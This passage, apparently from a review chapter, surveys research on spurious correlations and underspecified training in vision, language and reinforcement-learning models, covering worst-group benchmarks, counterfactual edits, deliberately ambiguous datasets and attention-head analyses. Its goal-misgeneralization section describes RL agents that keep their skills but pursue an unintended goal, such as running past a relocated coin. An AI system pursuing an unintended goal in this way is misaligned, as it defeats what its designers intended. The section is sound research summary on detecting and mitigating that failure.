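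Models do much worse without such treatment. SigLIP 2 scored 50.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds when Zaazou and Thomas used it *zero-shot*, with only descriptions of the classes and no further training. Natural photographs are also harder than composites. When SigLIP 2 had to distinguish two kinds of songbird, bramblings and bulbuls, in usual and unusual surroundings, their method raised its zero-shot worst-group accuracy from 36.3% to 56.7%.

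In the broadest recent survey, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public vision-language models zero-shot on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. The task in UrbanCars is to classify a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. Each picture also contains two unwanted cues, the scenery and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. There are two types each of car, scenery and object, which gives eight groups.

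The researchers ranked the models by size and by score and measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models are better at recognising objects but hardly better at ignoring two misleading cues at once. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, scored 86.4% and 31.2% respectively on the worst UrbanCars group. Random guessing would give 50%, so the second model was systematically wrong on that group.

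Large models also tend to differ from small ones in their training data and design, so Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons in which only the size changed. On average, the larger model's ImageNet accuracy was 2.6 points higher, but its worst-group score on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower. The UrbanCars score rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, so this is better evidence that increasing size doesn't reliably help than that it does harm.

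Better-filtered training data seemed to help more. Models trained on one curated set of about two billion picture-text pairs averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. The researchers attribute the 25-point gap to curation alone, which seems too strong because the models trained on the two sets also differ in design. But models trained on curated data also tended to do better when the researchers held the design fixed.

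These zero-shot results measure something slightly different from the early ones, because the models never saw the benchmarks' own training sets. Any association between pickups and countryside comes from the web. Using a different set of class descriptions raised the agreement between model size and UrbanCars score from 0.05 to 0.19. The largest model had 3.6 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how well much larger models would do.

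### Editing one input at a time

In Waterbirds, the birds on land and the birds on water are different individual birds, so the groups may differ in unintended ways. A *counterfactual edit* avoids this by changing only one attribute of an input.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowdworkers to revise film reviews so that positive reviews became negative and negative ones became positive, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. A review of a horror film therefore still described a horror film after its verdict changed, which matters because the word "horror" is a cue for a bad review.

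A recurrent neural network trained on 1,707 original reviews classified 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the edited ones. When trained on edited reviews instead, the same network classified 89.1% of edited reviews correctly but only 62.5% of originals. The accuracy of BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, fell only from 87.4% on originals to 82.2% on edited reviews. Broad pretraining thus removed much, but not all, of the drop in accuracy.

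A *contrast set* consists of a test example and slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different correct answer. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) had specialists, usually the people who built the data set, write these edits for ten data sets, and found that accuracy fell by as much as 25 points. They also measured *consistency*, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right. If each set has one positive and one negative version, a model that ignores the edited words gives both the same answer, so it scores 50% for accuracy but 0% for consistency.

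In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) used templates to write HANS, a set of new sentences that target a particular shortcut. They suspected that models predict entailment when the second sentence reuses the words of the first. For example, "the doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "the doctor paid the actor" but doesn't entail it.

HANS contains 30,000 generated sentence pairs, half of them entailments. They test the word-overlap rule, which predicts that a sentence entails any other sentence made up of its words, and two stricter versions, which require the shared words to form an unbroken sequence or a complete grammatical unit. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI, but on the HANS pairs that are not entailments it scored 16%, 4% and 16% for the three rules, where guessing would score 50%. Much of this failure comes from the training data, because MultiNLI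 contained 2,158 examples that fit the word-overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it.

In a follow-up, *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT 100 times with different random seeds. Accuracy on MultiNLI always fell between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on HANS sentences that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%. One network's result on such a test therefore may not hold for others trained by the same procedure.

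*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) started from 2,299 short restaurant reviews and asked crowdworkers to rewrite them so that the opinion of one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) changed. For example, a worker might make the service bad but keep the praise for the food. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. Other workers rated the sentiment towards each aspect and gave the whole review one to five stars. Researchers can then compare the change in a model's predicted stars with the change in the human ratings, one aspect at a time.

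### Whether training on edits helps

If edited examples expose a shortcut, adding them to the training data might remove it. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) reports that models trained on both original and edited examples seem to rely less on irrelevant words and do better on text from other sources.

Others found less benefit. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared edited and unedited training sets of similar size for the entailment task. Models trained on the edited sets generalized no better, and on some difficult test examples they were less robust.

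Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain that a model learns from the edits that the changed words matter, but may then neglect other useful words that the editors left alone. If most editors reverse a verdict by inserting "not", the model may learn about "not" and little about sarcasm. Edits can also strengthen an existing unwanted correlation if editors favour certain words. Edited examples therefore seem more dependable for testing than for training, unless the edits are varied.

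Some recent results with images are more favourable. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers up an object in a photograph and trains a model not to report the object based on its surroundings alone. Models trained this way wrongly reported fewer objects, and their overall performance held steady or improved in most tests.

### When an edit changes too much

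Editing a test image can add a new cue. Kirichenko and colleagues used pictures whose top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, and they blacked out that half to test whether a network could use the bottom half. They point out that the black area may look like evidence for a 1, which usually has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network could still be relying on the top half.

Editing an image can change it in ways people can't see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) shows that vision models pick up traces of image compression, resizing and even the make of camera. Someone who cuts out a duck, pastes it onto grass and saves the file may have changed the scenery, the duck's outline and the compression. If the model then gives a different answer, any of these changes could be the cause.

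A *placebo edit* helps to separate the effect of the scenery from the damage done by editing. It repeats the editing procedure but leaves the attribute of interest unchanged, for example by moving a duck from one lake to another. Suppose accuracy falls by 12 points when ducks move from water to land and by 4 points when they move to other water. About 8 points are then due to the kind of scenery, provided that cutting and pasting does the same damage in both cases. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) use this comparison in *Noise or Signal*. They paste objects onto backgrounds from the same class and from random classes, and measure reliance on the background by the difference in accuracy.

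As another check, judges who didn't write the edit can label the new version without being told what was supposed to change. If a CEBaB worker rewrites only the remarks about food but the judges also give the service a lower rating, the edit has altered two concepts. This catches unintended changes in meaning, but only in the aspects the judges rate. They can't detect a compression trace, so pictures still need a placebo edit.

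### Synthesising inputs on which two models disagree

Statisticians worked on a similar problem long before neural networks were common. Hunter and Reiner (1965), in *Designs for Discriminating Between Two Rival Models*, proposed choosing the next experiment x to maximise

(f₁(x) − f₂(x))²,

where f₁ and f₂ are the two models' predictions. Suppose one model predicts 2x and the other x², and x can be anything from 0 to 2. Both predict 0 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 2, so measurements there can't tell them apart. The gap is largest at x = 1, where they predict 2 and 1.

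However, a model with adjustable parameters might explain the new measurement after refitting. In *The Design of Experiments for Discriminating Between Two Rival Models*, Atkinson and Fedorov (1975) therefore looked for experiments that leave a large gap between the models' predictions even after the rival is fitted as closely as possible. Wang and Simoncelli (2008) applied the approach to images in *Maximum Differentiation (MAD) Competition*. They compared two measures of image quality by altering a picture to change one measure as much as possible while holding the other constant, then asked people whether the quality had changed.

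Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) applied this to neural networks in *Controversial Stimuli*. To make an image that network A calls a 3 and network B calls a 7, a computer adjusts the pixels to increase

min{ p_A(3), p_B(7) },

where p_A(3) is the probability A gives to the image being a 3. The score is high only if both networks are confident, and the full version also requires each network to reject the other's answer. Human participants then judged how likely it was that each digit was present. The researchers did the same with small photographs of objects.

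The networks that best predicted the human judgements modelled what images look like as well as which label belongs to each image. No network fully accounted for the judgements. The method also doesn't need a correct label in advance, because the networks are compared by how closely they match people's answers. Tests that use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network, depend on the assumption that the original label still applies.

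Some of these images may not look like anything to a person, which is Dasgupta's worry about constructed queries. Asking participants for a separate probability for each class reduces this problem, because they can rate every class as unlikely. A flaw that both networks share is a harder problem, because the networks will agree and the search will find no image that reveals it.

### Looking for candidates nobody named

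Someone has to choose the rival for each of these test sets in advance, whether it is scenery, negation, word overlap or a second network. A good score is evidence against that rival but provides little evidence about any other. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that JTT has this problem too, because someone has to know about the correlation to define the groups in the validation set.

An attribute that only approximates the real cue can still be useful. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without the gender label, using "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes instead. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the gender label and 37.8% for ordinary training. This probably worked because lipstick is closely related to gender, so the result doesn't show what happens when nobody suspects anything related to the real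 cue.

Removing a known cue can also make a model rely more on an unknown one. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), who introduced UrbanCars in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that reducing reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on another. By contrast, Stojnić and colleagues found that training a model to ignore traces of image compression also made it less sensitive to other traces of image processing. Whether reducing reliance on one cue also reduces reliance on others seems to depend on how closely related the cues are.

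Those traces are examples of cues that a designer is unlikely to name, because no one looking at the pictures would think to group them that way. Stojnić and colleagues found that compression settings are weakly correlated with the labels in ImageNet, and that in a large web collection, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test the effect, they gave each ImageNet class its own compression setting and varied the share of the class's pictures saved with that setting. As the correlation grew stronger, compression interfered more with the networks' recognition of objects.

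Some programs search for unnamed associations. Earlier ones, such as Domino, mostly look for patterns in the examples that a classifier gets wrong, so they need correct labels. SPELUNKA, which Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, introduced for image search, does not. It works as follows:

1. One model writes a caption for every picture in a collection, such as photographs of people.
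2. A language model extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions, and the program merges synonyms.
3. The vision-language model under test ranks the pictures by how well they match a query.
4. The program compares how often each description occurs among the top-ranked pictures and in the whole collection.

The captions will contain mistakes. Suppose the captioner mentions smiling in a share α of the pictures that show it and in a share β of those that don't. If s is the true share of smiling pictures in a set, the captions will report β + (α − β)s on average. When we subtract the figure for the whole collection from the figure for the top-ranked pictures, β cancels:

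reported difference = (α − β) × true difference.

With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 20 points is measured as 14. The measured difference has the correct direction whenever α is greater than β.

This result assumes that α and β are the same in both sets, which may not hold. Suppose 30% of the pictures in both sets show a smile, and the captioner produces no false positives. If it detects 80% of the smiles in the top-ranked pictures, perhaps because they are clearer, but only 60% in the whole collection, the program will report a 6-point difference that doesn't exist. Parent and colleagues got broadly similar results with several captioning models. This is some reassurance, though different captioners could share this weakness.

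When a collection of faces was searched for "good", one model ranked smiling people higher. When the query was "person", Asian women's share of the same model's high-ranked results exceeded their share of the collection by 18.7 points. Of 15 such associations that could be checked in a second collection of faces, 14 went in the same direction, so the associations seem to come from the models and not just from one set of photographs.

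They also tested how well the descriptions predict which pictures a model ranks in its top 5%. With 16 descriptions per query, the average score was 0.93 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), higher than the scores of adapted versions of the earlier programs. But a description can predict the ranking without being an unwanted cue. For example, "young girl" was among the top results for "person", which is not a mistake because a young girl is a person. Someone still has to decide which associations are mistakes, and then build a test set that separates the description from the intended concept.

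The program can also report only what its captioner describes. It might find that a model associates goodness with smiling, but it would probably miss the cues that Stojnić and colleagues found, because ordinary captions don't mention compression settings.

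## Training models on deliberately ambiguous data

Benchmarks such as CelebA and MultiNLI use a correlation that already existed in the data, but researchers can also create one on purpose. They choose two rules, build a training set on which the rules always agree, train many models on it, and test the models only where the rules disagree. Both rules fit the training data equally well, so the models' answers reveal the inductive bias of the learning method. The researchers also know that the correlation has no exceptions, because they made every example.

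### Two rules for asking a question

The design grew out of a debate about how children learn grammar. English speakers turn "the zebra does chuckle" into a question by moving "does" to the front. The rule could be to move the main verb's auxiliary or to move the first auxiliary in the sentence. These rules produce different questions only when another auxiliary comes before the main verb's, as in "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". Moving the main verb's auxiliary gives "do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", and moving the first gives "don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

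Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear such questions but all learn the main-verb rule anyway, so they must have an innate preference for rules based on sentence structure. Linguists have long disputed this argument, but it is easy to turn into an experiment.

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks to repeat a sentence or turn it into a question. During training, the networks only had to repeat sentences like the one about dancing zebras. At test time, they had to turn such sentences into questions, and the researchers checked the first word because the networks often garbled the rest.

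They trained 100 copies of each design from different random starting points. Two of the designs, the GRU and the LSTM, read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary of it, and engineers often treat them as interchangeable. With the same attention mechanism, the typical GRU moved the main verb's auxiliary 78% of the time and the typical LSTM only 5%. The GRU keeps the numbers in its summary between −1 and 1, while the LSTM doesn't. This limit has no obvious connection to grammar, but it seems to explain part of the difference. Adding it to the LSTM raised the LSTM's figure to 43%, and removing it from the GRU lowered the GRU's to 54%. In a third design, results ranged from 17% to 90% depending only on the random seed.

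A network that learns the main-verb rule may still have no general preference for grammatical structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore added a second task, changing a verb's tense, which could also be learned as a rule about structure or a rule about word order. Only networks built around the correct grammatical tree of each sentence learned the structural rule on both tasks.

### What pretraining changes

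Those networks started from random weights, whereas a modern language model is pretrained on a large amount of text before it is trained on a particular task. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how pretraining affects which rule a model learns. Their data set, MSGS, has 20 ambiguous tasks, each of which pairs one of four grammatical properties with one of five superficial ones. In one task, every training sentence has either both a main verb ending in "-ing" and the word "the", or neither. Every test sentence has exactly one of the two.

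The *linguistic bias score* is the correlation between a model's answers and the grammatical property on these test sentences. It is 1 if the model always follows the grammatical property, −1 if it always follows the superficial property, and 0 if it favors neither.

A low score could also mean that the model hasn't grasped the grammatical property. Warstadt and colleagues therefore trained each model on unambiguous versions of the tasks, one property at a time, and left out models that failed them. The test sentences also came from new templates, which might confuse a model whatever rule it had learned. As a control, the data set also includes sentences from the new templates on which the two properties still agree.

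The researchers pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Even models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical properties from unambiguous data, but when a superficial property fitted the data equally well, they strongly tended to use that instead. Only the public version used the grammatical property with some regularity in these cases.

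So a model can represent the intended concept long before it tends to use that concept. Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar in image networks that recognised birds but gave too much weight to the background. Later results on smaller models are consistent with this. *Mini Minds* (2023) tested small language models on 11 of the MSGS tasks and found that they nearly always did better on the unambiguous versions than the ambiguous ones.

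Warstadt and colleagues also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones for which only the grammatical rule gave the right label. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these sentences to switch to the grammatical rule, and the public version needed few or none. Today's language models are pretrained on far more than 30 billion words, so they may need even fewer for rules like these. More pretraining wouldn't necessarily help when the unintended rule is also based on something people write about, such as gender or hair colour.

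### Counting or nesting parentheses

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used a much simpler task, which let them compare hundreds of models. Each model reads a string of up to 40 parentheses and answers true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The two rules are

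equal count: o(n) = c(n)

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

The nesting rule accepts only strings in which every closing parenthesis matches an earlier opening one. Half the training strings satisfy both this rule and the counting rule, and half satisfy neither. The 1,000 test strings all have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but break the nesting rule. The researchers score answers by the nesting rule, so a model that learned it gets 100% and a model that learned the counting rule gets 0%.

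They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Each network had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three settings of *weight decay*, a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero. They trained 15 copies of each combination, varying the starting weights or the order of the training examples. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind as the training data.

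The number of layers had a large effect on scores on the test strings. No one-layer network learned nesting. Most two-layer networks came close, with scores most often around 90% and only 2% of networks scoring below 20%. Three-layer networks varied widely, with 20 of the 90 scoring below 10% and 13 scoring at least 90%. The number of heads made no significant difference.

Weight decay made the networks more alike, but it pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting and two-layer networks towards nesting. If weight decay favours simple rules, as researchers often suppose, then which rule is simpler depends on the network. Chance also mattered, and in some cases changing only the starting weights or only the order of the examples moved the test score by more than 90 points.

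Few of the 270 networks followed the nesting rule exactly. Only 28 scored 90% or more, and only three rejected every test string. Those that settled close to the rule often did so long after they had mastered the training strings, so a researcher who stopped when training accuracy levelled off could have ended up with a network that followed a different rule.

Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the parentheses, and all of them scored above 60%, closer to the nesting rule than to the counting rule. McCoy and colleagues' LSTMs, by contrast, had almost always followed word order rather than structure. Which of two rules a network learns is therefore a poor guide to which it will learn from another pair, even when both pairs seem to contrast structure with something simpler.

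### A rule that appears only on the test

When Li and colleagues grouped the networks by their answers to individual test strings, they found a third cluster of 18 networks, whose nearly identical answers matched neither rule. These networks answered "true" if the string began with an opening parenthesis and "false" if it began with a closing one. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay, and they made up 60% of the networks with those settings.

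These networks can't be classifying the training strings by their first symbol alone. Every properly nested string begins with an opening parenthesis, but so do half the false strings. That rule would therefore score about 75% on the training data, whereas these networks scored at least 99%.

Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule is left over from early in training, and that the network later learns to suppress it, but only on strings like those it trains on. Weight decay tends to remove computations that a network no longer needs, which would explain why the rule survives only in networks trained without weight decay. Many other one-layer networks also seemed to follow the first-symbol rule for part of their training. This evidence is suggestive, though the researchers could check individual answers at only five points in each run.

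The behaviour also has a simpler description. Consider the rule "equal count, and begins with an opening parenthesis".

| String | Equal count | Nesting | First symbol | Equal count and first symbol | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | true | true | yes |
| `(()(` | false | false | true | false | yes |
| `))()` | false | false | false | false | yes |
| `())(` | true | false | true | true | no |
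| `)(()` | true | false | false | false | no |

The combined rule fits every training string and gives the same answers as the first-symbol rule on the test strings. This makes it a candidate concept, like the "both" rule for cows on grass, but the design didn't account for it. There are other candidates, such as "equal count, and ends with a closing parenthesis", which fits the training data because properly nested strings always end with a closing parenthesis.

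An average score would have hidden the third rule. About 55% of the test strings begin with a closing parenthesis, so the 18 networks scored about 55%, which looks like a mixture of counting and nesting. Their answers on individual strings showed that they consistently followed the third rule.

### Predicting the rule from inside the network

Li and colleagues then asked whether the network's internal workings on ordinary training strings could predict which rule it would follow on the test strings. They looked at *attention heads*, the components of a transformer that determine how much information to take from each earlier position. These networks give their answer at a marker after the last parenthesis, so they examined how much weight each head gave to every parenthesis from that marker.

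A position is a *violation* if the closing parentheses outnumber the opening ones up to that point. In `())(()`, the running count of opening minus closing parentheses is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, so only the third position is a violation. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold on its weights separates all the violations from all the other positions. Li and colleagues called a head *hierarchical* if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

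Ninety-six percent of the two-layer and three-layer networks that had such a head on training strings favoured nesting on the test strings. But only 68% of the networks that favoured nesting had such a head, so checking for one would miss many of them.

Another measure is how often a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, where guessing gives 50%. The figures below are for held-out networks.

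| Predictor | Networks with familiar settings | Networks with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 85% | 73% |
| General attention statistics | 88% | 75% |
| Number of layers, heads and weight decay | 95% | 54% |

When a researcher has already trained similar networks, knowing a network's settings is more useful than examining its attention patterns. But the settings are almost useless for a new combination of layers and weight decay, while the attention patterns still help.

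A head can predict a rule without producing it. To test for this, the researchers made every head give equal weight to all earlier positions, which erases its pattern, and measured the test score again. The result depended on the type of head:

- *Violation-detecting heads* consistently give more weight to violations. Networks with these heads followed nesting less after the change.
- *Sign-matching heads* give more weight to violations only if the string ends on one, and otherwise give more weight to the other positions. Networks with these heads followed nesting *more* after the change, so the heads had been working against the rule that they predicted.

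Changing one head at a time had similar but smaller effects. However, the result depends on how Li and colleagues sorted the heads, which was by their behaviour on the test strings. When they sorted heads by their behaviour on training strings instead, erasing the patterns tended to reduce nesting for both types. A head identified from training data alone may therefore be more likely to support the rule than the main result suggests.

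The two ways of sorting differ because heads change their behaviour. Of the heads that tracked violations on training strings, 23% no longer did so reliably on the test strings. A quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to consistently favouring violations. Labels based on the heads' behaviour in training would therefore often be wrong on the test strings.

The attention change strongly affected test scores but lowered accuracy on training strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average. Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings and fail on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on training strings would have made these attention patterns seem unimportant.

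Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger transformers trained on question formation. An attention head that concentrated on the main verb's auxiliary again predicted the structural rule. Of the networks with such a head, 76% followed the rule, and 85% of the networks that followed the rule had such a head. Erasing these heads' patterns had almost no effect on either training or test sentences, so the heads were apparently not necessary for the rule in this task. Their causal role therefore differed between the two tasks, although they predicted the rule in both.

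### When most networks learn neither rule

The first-symbol networks were a small minority. In another experiment, almost all the networks did something the researchers hadn't named. That experiment used *groups*, which are sets with a well-behaved operation for combining any two elements into a third, such as adding hours on a clock.

A small case shows how two groups can overlap. Suppose each element consists of a number (0, 1 or 2) and a switch (off or on). In both groups, the switch of the result is on if exactly one of the two original switches was on. The numbers follow different rules, and both start again at 0 after 2:

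- Group A always adds the two numbers.
- Group B adds them if the first element's switch is off, and subtracts the second from the first if it is on.

Combining (1, off) with (2, off) gives (0, off) in both groups. Combining (1, on) with (2, off) gives (0, on) in group A but (2, on) in group B.

Six elements form 36 ordered pairs. The groups agree on all 18 pairs whose first switch is off. They also agree on the 6 of the other 18 whose second number is 0, because adding 0 and subtracting 0 give the same result. A network trained on these 24 pairs gets no evidence about which group it should learn, and its answers to the other 12 would show which one it learned.

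The experiment itself used two groups with 24 elements each. One, known as S4, consists of all the ways to rearrange four objects. The other combines the 12 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps with an independent switch. The groups agree on 336 of the 576 pairs. The researchers trained 10,000 small networks on the shared pairs, and on the remaining ones

- 6.5% followed S4,
- 0.5% followed the other group, and
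- about 93% followed neither.

Reporting only the networks that learned a group would have shown a 13-to-1 preference for S4, but those networks were 7% of the total.

This is less surprising given how many functions fit the training data. Even in the six-element case, each of the 12 unseen pairs has six possible answers, so there are 6^12 such functions, more than two billion, and only a few of them are group operations.

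At least some of the other 93% of networks did more than memorise pairs. In a related run with larger groups, networks that saw only 60% of the shared pairs learned to answer all of them correctly. The networks that learned neither group gave varied answers on the remaining pairs, and these answers weren't generally mixtures of the two groups. Some of these networks also scored low on the researchers' measures of complexity, so they may have found a simple rule that nobody has recognised.

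*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, by Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, examines a network that solves pictures of mazes. An obvious candidate for the network's method is *dead-end filling*, which blocks off dead ends one square at a time until only the route remains. This method fails on mazes with loops, because a loop has no dead end, and the network failed in the same way, leaving the loops in its answers. Across 143,000 mazes, the network's output matched dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, so the rule describes the network closely but not exactly.

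However, every maze in training had started in a dead end. When the researchers allowed starting points with several exits, accuracy on small mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would have solved them all. The starting point had seemed irrelevant, and no one could have told from the 98.8% result that it mattered.

In all three experiments, the researchers could generate any input and knew the correct answer under each rule, which tests on real data don't allow. Even so, they found networks that their rules didn't describe. Just picking whichever of two named rules fit better would have hidden this, so it helps to record how often a model's answers fit neither.

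### Agents that learn the wrong goal

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a reward. The same ambiguity arises when two goals lead to the same actions in every training situation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents usually ran past it to the end.

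The agents could still dodge enemies and jump over gaps. Langosco and colleagues call this combination of intact abilities and the wrong goal *goal misgeneralization*. They consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can do more harm while pursuing an unintended goal.

Agents trained in mazes behaved similarly. One agent, a mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner during training, went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not separated colour from shape, so following colour was an error only if the designers meant "line".

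"Run to the right" was one of several possible descriptions of what the CoinRun agents had learned. Since every training level ended in a wall, they might instead have learned to run to a wall. The researchers tested this by making the end wall permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there, but in all 114 cases in which the trained agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

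These agents also have a *critic*, which estimates future reward and helps train the component that chooses actions. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and hardly changed when a coin was visible. So the critic seems to have learned "reach the wall" while the agent's actions followed "go right", and neither had learned "get the coin". A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

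### How many distinguishing levels are enough

A few exceptions in training can change the outcome. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents ran past it much less often, and randomizing more levels reduced the error further. In the maze, they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. An agent that heads for the corner still earns reward when the cheese is nearby, so small changes in the cheese's position provide only weak evidence against the wrong goal.

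In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly in it and still fall well short on the right one. Suppose such levels make up a share α of training and the reward for each level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that fails only these levels loses at most α in average reward. If training stops once the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible, an agent pursuing the wrong goal can pass when α is no larger than ε. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 2%, training can stop with a mouse that always runs to the corner, even when the cheese is elsewhere.

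They propose training on a different quantity, the agent's *regret*:

regret on a level = best possible reward − the agent's reward.

Training minimises the largest regret that an adversary can cause by choosing the levels, rather than the average regret over a fixed set of levels. An adversary facing the corner-seeking mouse would move the cheese every time, raising the mouse's loss from 0.01 to as much as 1.

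The guarantee has a short proof. If the agent can see which level it is in, some strategy is optimal on every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is 0. A strategy whose maximum regret is within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every level, however rare the level was in training. Its average regret on any new mixture of those levels is therefore also at most ε.

Real training only approximates this, because the adversary has to find the bad levels and estimate the regret on them. The researchers compared ordinary training with several regret-based methods in three small maze games. Ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in two games and about 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based method worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. The most advanced adversary, when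 given the exact best possible reward, succeeded at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

Without that help, the adversary estimated the best possible reward from the best result so far. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, these estimates were so poor that training with the advanced adversary worked less well than ordinary training. When training contained no distinguishing levels, the methods failed unless the adversary could create some by editing existing levels.

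The approach doesn't require anyone to name the wrong goal in advance, which is an advantage over Group DRO, which needs group labels. But it requires a correct reward on every distinguishing level. In a maze, the program can compute that reward from the cheese's location. In less artificial tasks, someone would have to know the right behaviour in the unusual situations where the designers' instructions are most likely to be vague.

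### An agent that may not represent the coin

The language models in Warstadt and colleagues' study could represent the grammatical property even when they relied on another one, whereas the CoinRun agents may lack the intended concept altogether. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this lack in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, while trying to make an agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

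The agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. In new levels with the coin elsewhere, it could hand control to an expert agent that had trained with coins in random places. The researchers first had it ask for help whenever it was unsure of its next action. It rarely asked when it met the misplaced coin, and mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already run past the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than asking when unsure.

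Trinh and colleagues trained two helper programs on the new levels to see how well such programs could decide when the expert should take over. One received the game's raw images, and the other received only the agent's internal representation of them.

| Helper's input | Asks for help when the coin is present | Asks for help when the coin is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

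The helper with raw images asked for help only when a coin was present. The other helper's requests didn't seem to depend on where the coin was, and it asked mostly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation doesn't capture the coin.

That is plausible, since the agent could earn every training reward by running right, without keeping track of the coin. But the evidence is indirect. Both helpers performed very well, so the second may have learned to use ledges because they were a good enough cue, even if the representation contained some trace of the coin. Training a probe to detect the coin from the same representation would be a more direct test.

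Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agents missed it less often than that, even when every training coin had been at the end of the level, so the coin seems to have influenced them at least slightly.

If Trinh and colleagues are right about their agent, its activations contain no concept of the coin that the designers could find and use as its goal. The designers would have to train it further on levels where detecting the coin affects how well it performs.

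## Learning several hypotheses and choosing between them

Ordinary training returns one model even when several rules fit the data. Some researchers instead train several models that all fit the labels but give different answers on new inputs, then ask a person which one learned the intended concept. If the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, one classifier would ideally learn the animal and another the background. The correct label for one photograph of a cow on sand would then show which classifier to keep.

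This approach still needs inputs that break the correlation, but nobody has to label them before training or name the unwanted rule. Lee and colleagues call their version DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate".

### How DivDis trains its heads

DivDis uses one network with several output layers, called *heads*. The heads share all the earlier layers, but each one gives its own label to every input. The network trains on labelled pictures, which show only cows on grass and camels on sand, and on unlabelled pictures, which also include some cows on sand and camels on grass.

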